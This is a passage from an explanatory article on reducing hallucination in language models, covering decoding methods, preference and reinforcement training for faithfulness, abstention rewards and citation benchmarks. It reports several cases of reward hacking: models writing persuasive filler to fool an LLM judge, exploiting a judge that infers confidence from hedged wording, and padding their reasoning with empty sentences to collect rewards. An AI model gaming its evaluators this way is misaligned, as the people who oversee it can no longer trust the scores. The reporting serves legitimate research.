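A better test compares the same model with and without reasoning. In HKU Business School's paired results, reasoning improved only the factual scores, although the school concluded that reasoning models avoid hallucinations better. Reasoning raised Claude 4 Opus's factual score from 64 to 73 but lowered its faithfulness score from 96 to 92. Doubao 1.5 Pro went from 57 to 60 on facts and from 88 to 84 on faithfulness. Each drop in faithfulness may amount to a single test item, so the evidence is weak. However, the drops are in the same direction as Vectara's results, and the test did not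 use HHEM.

My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it blamed reasoning alone.

The inferences, the length of the summaries and the detector's biases could each explain part of the gap. Separating their effects would require human labels on the same model's summaries with reasoning switched on and off.

### Invented citations in court

Errors from memory matter in law because legal arguments depend on earlier cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing several nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

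The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. Its total cannot be turned into a hallucination rate, because the database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. An increase in the total could reflect more errors, more use of AI or greater suspicion among judges.

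The database also covers both kinds of error. An invented case is usually a parametric hallucination, while a misquotation of a real case may come from misreading a judgment the lawyer had supplied. A reader can catch an invented case by looking up the citation, but has to read the judgment to catch a misquotation. Some legal benchmarks now treat such mistakes as disqualifying. Artificial Analysis' version of a test by Harvey, which covers 120 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

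## Making answers keep to the supplied text

Readers can catch a misquoted judgment more easily if the chatbot has to copy out the passage it relies on, because they can search the judgment for those words. This only requires changing the prompt. Developers with access to a model can also change how it picks each token, or train it to stay closer to its context. Most of these methods reduce memory override, where the model answers from its training instead of the supplied text, more than they reduce misreading. A model that follows its context more closely also repeats more of the context's mistakes.

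### Instructions and quotations

The simplest measure is an instruction such as "Answer only from the memo, and say so if the answer is not there." Jeripity Venkata's tests showed that such instructions work very well against memory override in current models.

Older models needed more help to keep to the supplied text. Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed presenting the text as a person's statement and asking what that person thinks, to make clear that the question is about the text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) object in *Trusting Your Evidence* that such prompts work only on large models already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

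Telling a model to use only the supplied text does less to prevent misreading. A model that writes "12 March" when the date in the memo is "2 March" has followed the instruction but misread the date. Vectara's leaderboard gives models such an instruction, and several still had hallucination rates above 10 percent.

Requiring a model to quote the supplied text makes some misreadings visible. If a chatbot had to support each claim about the office memo with the memo's exact words, it would have to print "most of our government clients will be close by" next to its claim that "All the government clients will be close by", and the reader would see the difference. A program can also catch invented quotations without an entailment model by searching the memo for the quoted words.

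The search cannot establish that a quotation supports the claim. To support "Priya Nair takes charge on 2 March", the chatbot could accurately quote the sentence with the date and the sentence about Nair, although the memo never connects them. Someone still has to compare the claim with the quotation, but that is quicker than checking the claim against a 300-page file. A citation that names only a document saves less work, since the reader has to find the passage first. Quotations are less suited to claims that require calculation. A financial report may give two revenue figures without stating that revenue grew by 15 percent, so the answer should show both figures and the calculation.

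### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues changed how the model picks its words. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In context-aware decoding, the model runs twice at each step, once with the context $c$ and the question $x$ and once with the question alone. The program then combines the two scores for each candidate token $y_t$:

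$$(1+a)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \;-\; a\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If a token has probability $p_c$ with the context and $p_0$ without it, its new weight is $p_c\,(p_c/p_0)^a$, where $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment and $a=0$ gives ordinary decoding. This favors tokens that the context made more likely over tokens that the model would have written anyway.

Suppose a document names Lyon as the capital of France, and consider only two candidate answers, with $a=1$.

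| | Without the document | With the document | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20 | 0.89 |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60² / 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.11 |

Ordinary decoding would favour Paris. The document made Lyon eight times as likely, and the formula amplifies that increase. With $a=0.5$, Lyon's probability would be 0.70.

Shi and colleagues set the strength of the adjustment to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it raised the score of LLaMA-30B's summaries on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8. In summarizing one actor's obituary, ordinary decoding gave the actor's age as 82, which the article did not mention, and adjusted decoding left it out. To test knowledge conflicts, they used passages like those of Longpre and colleagues, with the answer replaced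 by another name. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Model | Altered passages, ordinary | Altered passages, adjusted | Original passages, ordinary | Original passages, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA and GPT-Neo were not trained to follow instructions and did badly even on the original passages, so part of their gain probably reflects closer attention to the passage in general. FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, gained four points on the altered passages but lost three on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's training on those questions. Current chatbots are more like FLAN-T5 and already adopt most false statements in a document, so they have less to gain from the method.

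Context-aware decoding is a poor remedy for misreading because it strengthens whatever the model took from the text, including its mistakes. If the model has no memory of the answer, $p_0$ in the formula is about the same for every candidate and cancels out, which leaves $p_c^{\,1+a}$. If the model gives "12 March" a probability of 0.6 and "2 March" 0.4 after reading the memo, decoding with $a=1$ raises "12 March" to 0.69.

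### When the text adds nothing

A passage can also mention a wrong answer without endorsing it. Suppose an article on French cities discusses Lyon but does not name the capital, and raises Lyon's probability from 0.05 to 0.20. Under ordinary decoding, Paris is still four times as likely as Lyon. With $a=1$, the adjusted weights are 0.80 for Lyon and 0.67 for Paris, so Lyon becomes the more likely answer.

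Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, use the term "neutral regression" for this kind of loss, in which a model changes a correct answer after being given a text that adds nothing useful. They took questions that models answered correctly and confidently without a text, then added either a passage restating the answer or one with a similar but wrong detail, such as a nearby year. All five models, including GPT-5.2, lost some correct answers even under ordinary decoding, mostly because of the misleading passages.

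Context-aware decoding made the losses worse. In one case, the model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage named Michael Gambon. With ordinary decoding, the model answered Gambon whether or not it had the passage, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

Tao and Agrawal's own decoder chooses at each token between the model's predictions with and without the text. If the two nearly agree and the prediction without the text clearly favours one token, the decoder uses that prediction. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the text if that one clearly favours a token. It mixes the two only when neither condition holds. They found that mixing was rarely necessary, so most of the benefit comes from deciding when to use the text.

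Their decoder is designed to give correct answers rather than faithful ones. In one example, a model was asked when the United States normalised relations with China. It had learned the correct date, 1 January 1979, but the supplied passage mentioned only an announcement in 1978. The new decoder gave the 1979 date, while the others answered 1978. This is useful when only correctness matters, as in a quiz, but an answer that presented the 1979 date as the passage's content would be context-unfaithful.

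### Boosting words that appear in the text

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, raise the scores of words in the text instead of subtracting the model's memory. If $V_S$ is the set of tokens that occur in the source, the new score of token $w$ is

$$\tilde l_t(w) = l_t(w) + \Delta_t(w) \quad \text{for } w \in V_S,$$

and all other scores stay the same. A bonus of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to tokens without one.

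The simplest version gives every source token the same bonus. Another sets the bonus once per answer, making it larger the more the source changes the model's next-token prediction. The most elaborate version also divides this bonus unevenly among the source tokens, giving more to those that the model is attending to or that are close in meaning to the rest of the source.

The table compares the percentage accuracy of this last version with that of context-aware decoding and AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts more strongly the more the predictions with and without the text differ.

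| Model | Text and memory agree: context-aware | AdaCAD | Boosting | Text and memory conflict: context-aware | AdaCAD | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 47.9 | 39.7 | 64.0 | 44.9 | 74.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.8 | 48.4 | 73.4 | 58.5 | 86.5 | 32.4 |

Boosting outperforms subtraction when the text and the model's memory agree, but does much worse when they conflict. A modest bonus can't overcome a strong memory, whereas subtraction penalises the remembered answer in proportion to its strength. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show how much boosting adds to a model that already uses the text fairly well. Three annotators rated boosting's outputs the most faithful, at 4.31 out of 5 against 4.03 for AdaCAD, even though half of the sample came from the conflicting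 passages, where boosting was least accurate.

Boosting should prevent some misreadings. The number 12 does not appear in the office memo, so boosting would give a bonus to "2 March" but not to "12 March". But it would not have prevented the summary that credited José Aldo's title defence to Conor McGregor, because both names appear in the article.

All these decoding methods need the model's token scores, which many commercial services do not provide. Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD also need a second run of the model for every token.

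### Training on altered documents

Further training stores the preference for the text in the weights, so it adds nothing to the cost of each answer. Context-DPO, a method that Bi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses pairs of answers to questions about altered documents. With a document that names Lyon as the capital of France, the preferred answer is Lyon and the rejected one is Paris. The method takes its name from direct preference optimisation, which minimises

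$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the question with its document, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls as Lyon becomes more likely, and Paris less likely, than before training.

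Such pairs directly target cases where the model's memory overrides the document. They do little to reduce misreading, because the rejected answers all come from the model's memory. When the document supports a false answer, the pairs also train the model to prefer it to the true one.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model writes itself. In the method most of these researchers use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

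$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. CANOE, by Si and colleagues (2025), applies a version of this to tasks based on a supplied text, and trains short and long answers together.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, object that a method like CANOE's scores only the outcome. A reasoning model may misstate the text partway through its reasoning and still reach the right answer, and $A_i$ then rewards every token, including those in the misstatement.

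Nie and colleagues first measured how often small reasoning models were unfaithful to the supplied text, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave faithful answers to 67 percent of questions about news articles, but only 6 percent of its chains of reasoning were free of unfaithful sentences. Many of those sentences had little to do with the answer. When they counted only the sentences that mattered most to the answer, 39 percent of the chains had no unfaithful ones.

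Their remedy is FaithRL, one of two unrelated methods given that name in 2026. Vectara's detector, HHEM, checks each sentence of the reasoning against the text. The program cuts the reasoning just before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, so that training can compare the bad continuation with a new one. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole reasoning gets −1.

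Models soon learned to earn the sentence rewards by writing supported sentences that added no information. Nie and colleagues therefore added penalties for repetition and for returning to the same point. The table shows averages over five sets of questions, with accuracy measured by word overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Faithful answers: before | Answer-only reward | FaithRL | Accuracy: before | Answer-only reward | FaithRL |
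|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B version) | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 44.9% | 38.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 60.2% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 73.7% |

Rewarding only the answer made Qwen3-1.7B's answers clearly less faithful, with almost no gain in accuracy. It made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but the reasoning behind them less faithful.

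Nie and colleagues tested whether unfaithful reasoning matters when the answer is right by having GPT-5.2 write new questions about the points that the models had misstated. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59 percent of them and Qwen3-1.7B to 49 percent. Those rates overstate the danger, because for each case the researchers kept whichever of five questions caused the most errors. The test also weakens their case against answer-only rewards, because training with them didn't make the DeepSeek model more vulnerable to its own misstatements. Its faithful answers to these questions rose from 41 to 53 percent after answer-only training, compared with 66 percent after FaithRL.

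### Rewarding evidence and refusal

The other method called FaithRL comes from Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in a paper of the same name whose subtitle begins "Learning to Reason Faithfully". They worked with questions that require facts from several documents, and made some unanswerable by removing one of the documents needed. The remaining documents still look relevant, so matching keywords won't reveal that one is missing.

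Their reward depends on the model's right and wrong answer rates before training. If it answered a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and a share $y_0$ wrongly, a correct response scores $+y_0$, a wrong one $-x_0$, and an unnecessary "I don't know" zero. Refusing an unanswerable question counts as correct. Llama-3.1-8B started at 54 percent right and 33 percent wrong on MuSiQue, the question set used for training. At those rates, answering an answerable question has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeds $0.54/(0.54+0.33)$, or about 62 percent.

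A verifier also checks which evidence each reasoning step uses. When a response scores above its group's average, training rewards only the steps that rest on the required documents. When it scores below, training penalizes only the other steps, so later errors don't count against sound early steps.

| Average over three test sets | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong |
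|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Answer-only reward | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

In Qwen, the share of reasoning steps that the evidence supported rose from 51 to 83 percent during training. It did not rise meaningfully with answer-only rewards, but Gui and colleagues did not report the decline that Nie and colleagues saw. Gui and colleagues' answer-only training also roughly halved Llama's wrong answers. One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that this training included unanswerable questions, so a model could earn the reward by refusing to answer. The evidence therefore suggests that rewarding only the answer can make reasoning less faithful, depending on the model and the questions.

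Most of the drop in wrong answers seems to come from the new scoring of refusals. In Qwen, that change alone cut wrong answers from 14.4 to 8.8 percent, but correct answers also fell by three points. Crediting individual steps recovered most of that loss. The method needs training data that lists the evidence for each question, which few companies have for their own documents.

### Training a model together with its detector

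A detector can supply the training signal too. In RAGognizer, Ridder and colleagues attach a small classifier to a middle layer of the model. The classifier predicts whether each token is a hallucination, and the combined loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{detect}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $\mathcal L_{\text{detect}}$ is the classifier's error, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, balances the two. An ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged. Here the classifier's errors also adjust small additions to the model's weights, which pushes the model to represent supported and unsupported text differently.

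The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations. Half of the prompts contained the passage with the answer and half did not.

| | Llama-2-7B: before | Trained on reference answers only | Trained with detector | Qwen3-4B: before | Trained with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Answer in the passages | 43.0 | 60.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
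| Answer missing | 70.9 | 26.8 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Training Llama on reference answers alone made it refuse two thirds of all prompts, including many it could have answered. Its refusal and hallucination rates add up to more than 100 percent, so some refusals must have counted as hallucinations, presumably because the model falsely claimed that the passages lacked the answer. With the detector, it refused 45 percent of prompts, close to the ideal of 50 percent.

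The fall from 57.0 to 13.3 percent is large mainly because Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, was poor at this task. The newer Qwen3-4B had little room to improve. The test came from the same pipeline as the training data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled both, with one person checking 100 of its labels. Ridder and colleagues tested only single questions and did not check whether the training harmed the model's other abilities. Since they chose facts too recent for the models to know, the reduction concerns invention and misreading. The test did not measure whether a model trained this way would still override a text that contradicts its memory.

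### Judges and databases in Beam's training

Large developers now train models for faithfulness as part of general post-training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two sets of reinforcement learning tasks for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The tasks focus on contexts longer than 32,000 tokens.

In one set, the model writes a long response about Wikipedia articles or web pages, with up to 40 documents on one topic combined. Some requests need four to seven linked steps of searching and calculation. One judge checks each claim against the documents. Another checks that the response deals with every part of the request, because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little.

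Judges can be manipulated as well as make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a reward based on whether a judge thought the answer was correct. After long training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write things like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four judges' scores did not prevent this, but showing the judge the true answer to 1 percent of the problems largely did.

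Reflection AI found that judges become less reliable as the context gets longer, so its other set of tasks doesn't use them. The pipeline computes each answer by running a SQL query on a database. A query might, for example, find the region with the most returned orders and then add up that region's sales. The pipeline then writes the relevant records into documents and adds distracting ones. The model has to work out the answer from the documents, and a program compares its answer with the computed one.

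After training that included both sets, Beam scored 67 percent on LongBench-v2, a test of questions about long texts. That is a measure of correct answers. It does not reveal how often Beam adds unsupported statements to a long response, or how much of the score came from these tasks, since the same training covered many others. (Beam's training to admit gaps in its own memory is a separate part, which concerns parametric errors.)

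### Obeying a false text

A model that always followed its context would repeat the office memo's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark by Ming and colleagues, tests how models handle three kinds of difficult context.

| Context | What the model receives | Faithful response |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | A relevant text without the answer | Say that the answer is unknown |
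| Inconsistent | Documents that support different answers | Report the conflict |
| Counterfactual | A text that contradicts common knowledge | Give the text's answer |

The model should follow the supplied text only in the last row. In the first row there is nothing to follow, and in the second, following one document means ignoring another.

Rentschler and Roberts raised the counterfactual score by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 reading questions, none from FaithEval. In one version, they added a reward based on a further question to the judge: "Is the answer supported by the context, regardless of whether it seems factually correct?" Accuracy on FaithEval's counterfactual contexts rose from 28.2 percent to 61.8 percent with rewards for correct answers alone, and to 70.4 percent with the extra reward. The test had only 300 questions, so the gain from the extra reward is uncertain by several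 points.

The extra reward lowered accuracy on ordinary reading questions from 62.1 to 57.0 percent. Most of that loss came from DROP, a question set whose answers often require counting or arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 50.7 to 24.2 percent. The judge may have treated calculated numbers as unsupported because they do not appear in the text. Entailment models have the same weakness with percentages.

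A score of 70.4 percent also means that the model gave the false answer to 70.4 percent of the questions. This is correct behaviour when the user is analysing a novel or a disputed witness statement, but when the user asks a factual question and the chatbot relies on an unreliable web page, it repeats the page's error as its own answer.

Another of Rentschler and Roberts' experiments shows how training can accidentally produce this obedience. They gave a model mathematics problems with the correct answer attached and rewarded correct answers. When they later attached a random wrong answer instead, the model tended to produce an argument for it, because the attached answers had always been correct in training. A model rewarded for sound reasoning from the question got more than 80 percent of the same problems right. Longpre and colleagues' models similarly learned to rely on passages that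 always contained the answer.

Training on texts that lack the answer is a partial safeguard. Models trained this way by Gui and colleagues and by Ridder and colleagues learned to decline more of the questions that the text could not answer. But a false text appears to contain the answer, so learning to recognise missing answers gives a model no reason to decline. The reward used by Gui and colleagues also distinguishes only right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so a model gets no credit for reporting that two documents disagree.

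A prompt can ask the model to report what the text claims and to list any reasons to doubt it separately, so that the model's corrections are not mistaken for the text's claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could probably do this, since they mostly gave their own answers when Jeripity Venkata asked for them. However, these corrections are only as reliable as the model's memory.

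## Reducing errors from memory

If a document names the wrong capital, a model can correct it from memory only if it has learned the right one. When the model's memory is wrong or empty, developers can let it look the fact up, train it to decline to answer when it is unsure, or adjust it so that it favors true statements over false ones more often. Of these methods, only looking the fact up reliably gives the model information it lacks.

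### Replacing recall with reading

When a user asks for Adam Kalai's birthday, a system with retrieval queries a search engine and adds the pages it finds to the model's context. The model then has to find the date on one of them. How often the date appeared in training no longer matters, because one page is enough. The model can also tell similar people apart more easily, as Hu and colleagues found when they gave models the profiles of both scientists.

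Errors remain when the search misses the right page and when the model misreads it. If the search finds a page with the answer for a share $r$ of questions, the overall error rate is

$$r\,e_{\text{read}} + (1-r)\,e_{\text{miss}},$$

where $e_{\text{read}}$ is the error rate with the right page in the context and $e_{\text{miss}}$ the rate without it. Take $r = 0.9$, $e_{\text{read}} = 0.03$ and $e_{\text{miss}} = 0.5$, which are invented figures. The overall rate is 7.7 percent, and nearly two thirds of the errors come from the tenth of questions on which the search failed. A better search engine would reduce those errors, but so would a model that admitted it had found nothing instead of falling back on memory.

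Retrieval fixes nearly all errors from memory on short questions with a single answer. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1 percent accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, and about 3 percent of that benchmark's questions are thought to be faulty. They built HALLUHARD because such tests had become too easy for models that can search.

### Long answers with citations

HALLUHARD has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. In one legal question, the model has to say whether a court would admit a witness's testimony in the trial of a mechanic accused of assaulting a nurse. The witness would testify that the mechanic talked the night before the alleged assault about going to visit his mother in a distant city. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second language model plays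 the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

The prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. For the three subjects other than coding, a judge takes up to five claims from each response, looks for each cited source and reads its text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For coding, the judge reads the whole response and fails it if any install command, import or function call is invented. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for coding, the percentage of responses that failed.

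| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Newer models have replaced both and probably hallucinate less, since GPT-5.2 had already improved on GPT-5 by 13 points with reasoning turned off in both.

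The rates without search count a true claim as a failure if its citation is wrong, so they are not rates of false statements. A model without search has to produce author names and titles from memory. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* used a chatbot this way, but few people would do so for work that needs references.

### Sources that exist but don't support the claim

In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper is real and the citation is accurate, but the paper says that SimpleQA's reference answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would miss the error.

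The research questions have separate published failure rates for citations and for content. Subtracting the citation failure rate from the total failure rate gives the rate of claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it.

| Research questions | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
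| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad citations from both models' answers. In GPT-5.2's answers, however, claims that misreport a real source were about as common with search as without it, partly because more of the citations were now real. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that the source did not support fell with search from 66 to 49 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 74 to 24 percent for Opus 4.5.

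The difference between the models probably has to do with which sources they could read. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude models cited more encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that finds a paper's title but can't open the paper has to fill in the details from the search result or from memory, and the citation then makes recalled details look as if the model had read them. Where the model did open the page and still misreported it, retrieval has replaced a parametric error with a context-unfaithful one.

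The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims, its verdicts on content matched the joint verdicts of two human annotators 87.9 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. It processes at most about 1,500 words of the evidence it has collected, so it can miss support elsewhere in a long paper.

Errors also persist within a conversation. Outside coding, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. Those references were already in the context, so the model could copy them without recalling anything. Asking the question again in a new conversation removes them from the context.

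### Can search make errors more common?

In the first table, search raised GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions from 33.5 to 35.6 percent and Opus 4.5's rate on coding from 25.7 to 29.0 percent. Neither rise is large enough to rule out chance. With about 1,500 claims per legal result and 600 responses per coding result, the 95 percent margins on the differences are roughly 3.4 and 5 points, and they would be wider if they accounted for several claims coming from the same conversation. Without search, GPT-5.2's legal rate also varied between 25.7 and 33.5 percent depending on how much reasoning it did, and more reasoning did not consistently lower it.

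Search did not help GPT-5.2 much with law, though it helped Opus 4.5. A bar exam question like the one about the mechanic describes an imaginary case, so no web page contains the answer. The model has to recall or find the right rule and then apply it, and search helps only with finding the rule.

### A score that makes declining worthwhile

When search is unavailable, too slow or unsuccessful, the model has to judge whether its memory is good enough to answer. In a test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about invented artworks and papers but tended to guess about obscure real ones. Even a few mentions of a name in the training data may be enough to trigger the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues described.

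Ordinary grading rewards those guesses, so the obvious remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that believes its answer has a probability $p$ of being right expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,c .$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set this expression to zero at $p = t$. That gives $c = t/(1-t)$, and the expected score becomes

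$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive when $p$ is greater than $t$ and negative when it is smaller. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should decline.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
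| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic assumes $p$ is accurate. A model that is right 60 percent of the time but is 90 percent confident will answer at $t = 0.75$ and lose points. Instructions alone may not prevent this, since the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero even when the prompt stated the reward for abstaining. Reinforcement learning can score many of the model's own answers by this rule, so overconfidence lowers its reward. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule with $t = 0.5$.

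### How Beam learned to decline

Reflection AI gave Beam a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to rewards of +1, 0 and −1, so answering again gives a higher average reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. The questions came from web documents in Beam's pre-training data, such as which Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). Beam had therefore probably been trained on most of the facts already, and the new training dealt with whether it had retained them.

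The first difficulty was that Beam hardly ever declined to answer. GRPO, the training method introduced in the previous section, compares several responses to the same question, in this case 16. If all of them are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Reflection AI therefore fine-tuned Beam on examples before using GRPO. About two thirds of the examples were refusals and the rest were correct answers.

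An earlier version of Beam, already trained to decline, supplied these examples. It answered each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. A question became an example of declining if the model mostly refused and was wrong whenever it answered. It became an example of answering if the model mostly answered and was right every time it did. The labels have to come from Beam because another model's examples would mark the wrong facts as known. Teaching Beam to answer what it doesn't know could encourage it to make things up, and teaching it to decline what it does know would waste its knowledge.

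For the reinforcement learning that followed, Reflection AI kept questions on which Beam's responses earned different rewards. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are wrong and four decline. The average reward is 0.125, so the refusals are above average and become more likely. If 12 are right and four decline, the average is 0.875, and the refusals become less likely. The model can thus learn from the same three rewards to decline one question and answer another.

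In both of those groups, any reward for declining between 0 and 1 would produce the same update, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. The value matters when a group contains all three outcomes. With four right answers, six wrong ones and six refusals, a reward of 0.5 puts the refusals above the average of 0.44, while a reward of 0.25 would put them below the average of 0.34. The choice of $t$ therefore mostly affects questions on which the model is sometimes right, sometimes wrong and sometimes declines to answer.

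During training, Beam made confident errors less often, while its accuracy on questions whose answers it already knew stayed about the same. The held-out test for this had only 117 questions. Reflection AI says the training taught the model no new facts and reduced wrong answers without increasing right ones.

Reinforcement learning also reduced a side effect of reasoning. Before this training, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41 percent of the test questions it had declined at low effort. Afterwards, the figure was 12 percent. This may help to explain why studies of reasoning and abstention have had conflicting results. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning turned on, while DeepSeek's models declined less often. How a developer trained the model may matter more than whether it reasons.

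The released Beam model is not exceptional at recall. Its net score on the original AA-Omniscience was 10.8, compared with 22.6 for GLM 5.3 and 6.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Questions of this kind made up only about 3 percent of the reinforcement learning tasks in the stage that taught calibration. The released model also combines the result of that stage with a separately trained model for coding and other agentic work.

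### Rewarding hedged answers

An earlier reward for Beam had five levels, from highest to lowest: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, a refusal, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In principle this is a better reward, because "It was probably 1948" can be more useful to a reader than a refusal. But the judge inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit that. Reflection AI went back to three levels and had the judge treat hedged answers as refusals. "It was probably 1948" then earned 0.5 whether or not the year was right, so the reward did not train Beam to make its hedged guesses accurate.

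RLCR, another method from 2025, avoids judging tone by having the model state its confidence as a number $q$. The reward is

$$z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. A model that is right 60 percent of the time expects 0.36 if it reports 60 percent, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. The model always answers, and the user or a program decides which answers are confident enough to use. A pharmacy could require 99 percent and a quiz 50 percent with the same model, whereas Beam's threshold is fixed in its weights.

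### Correct answers withheld

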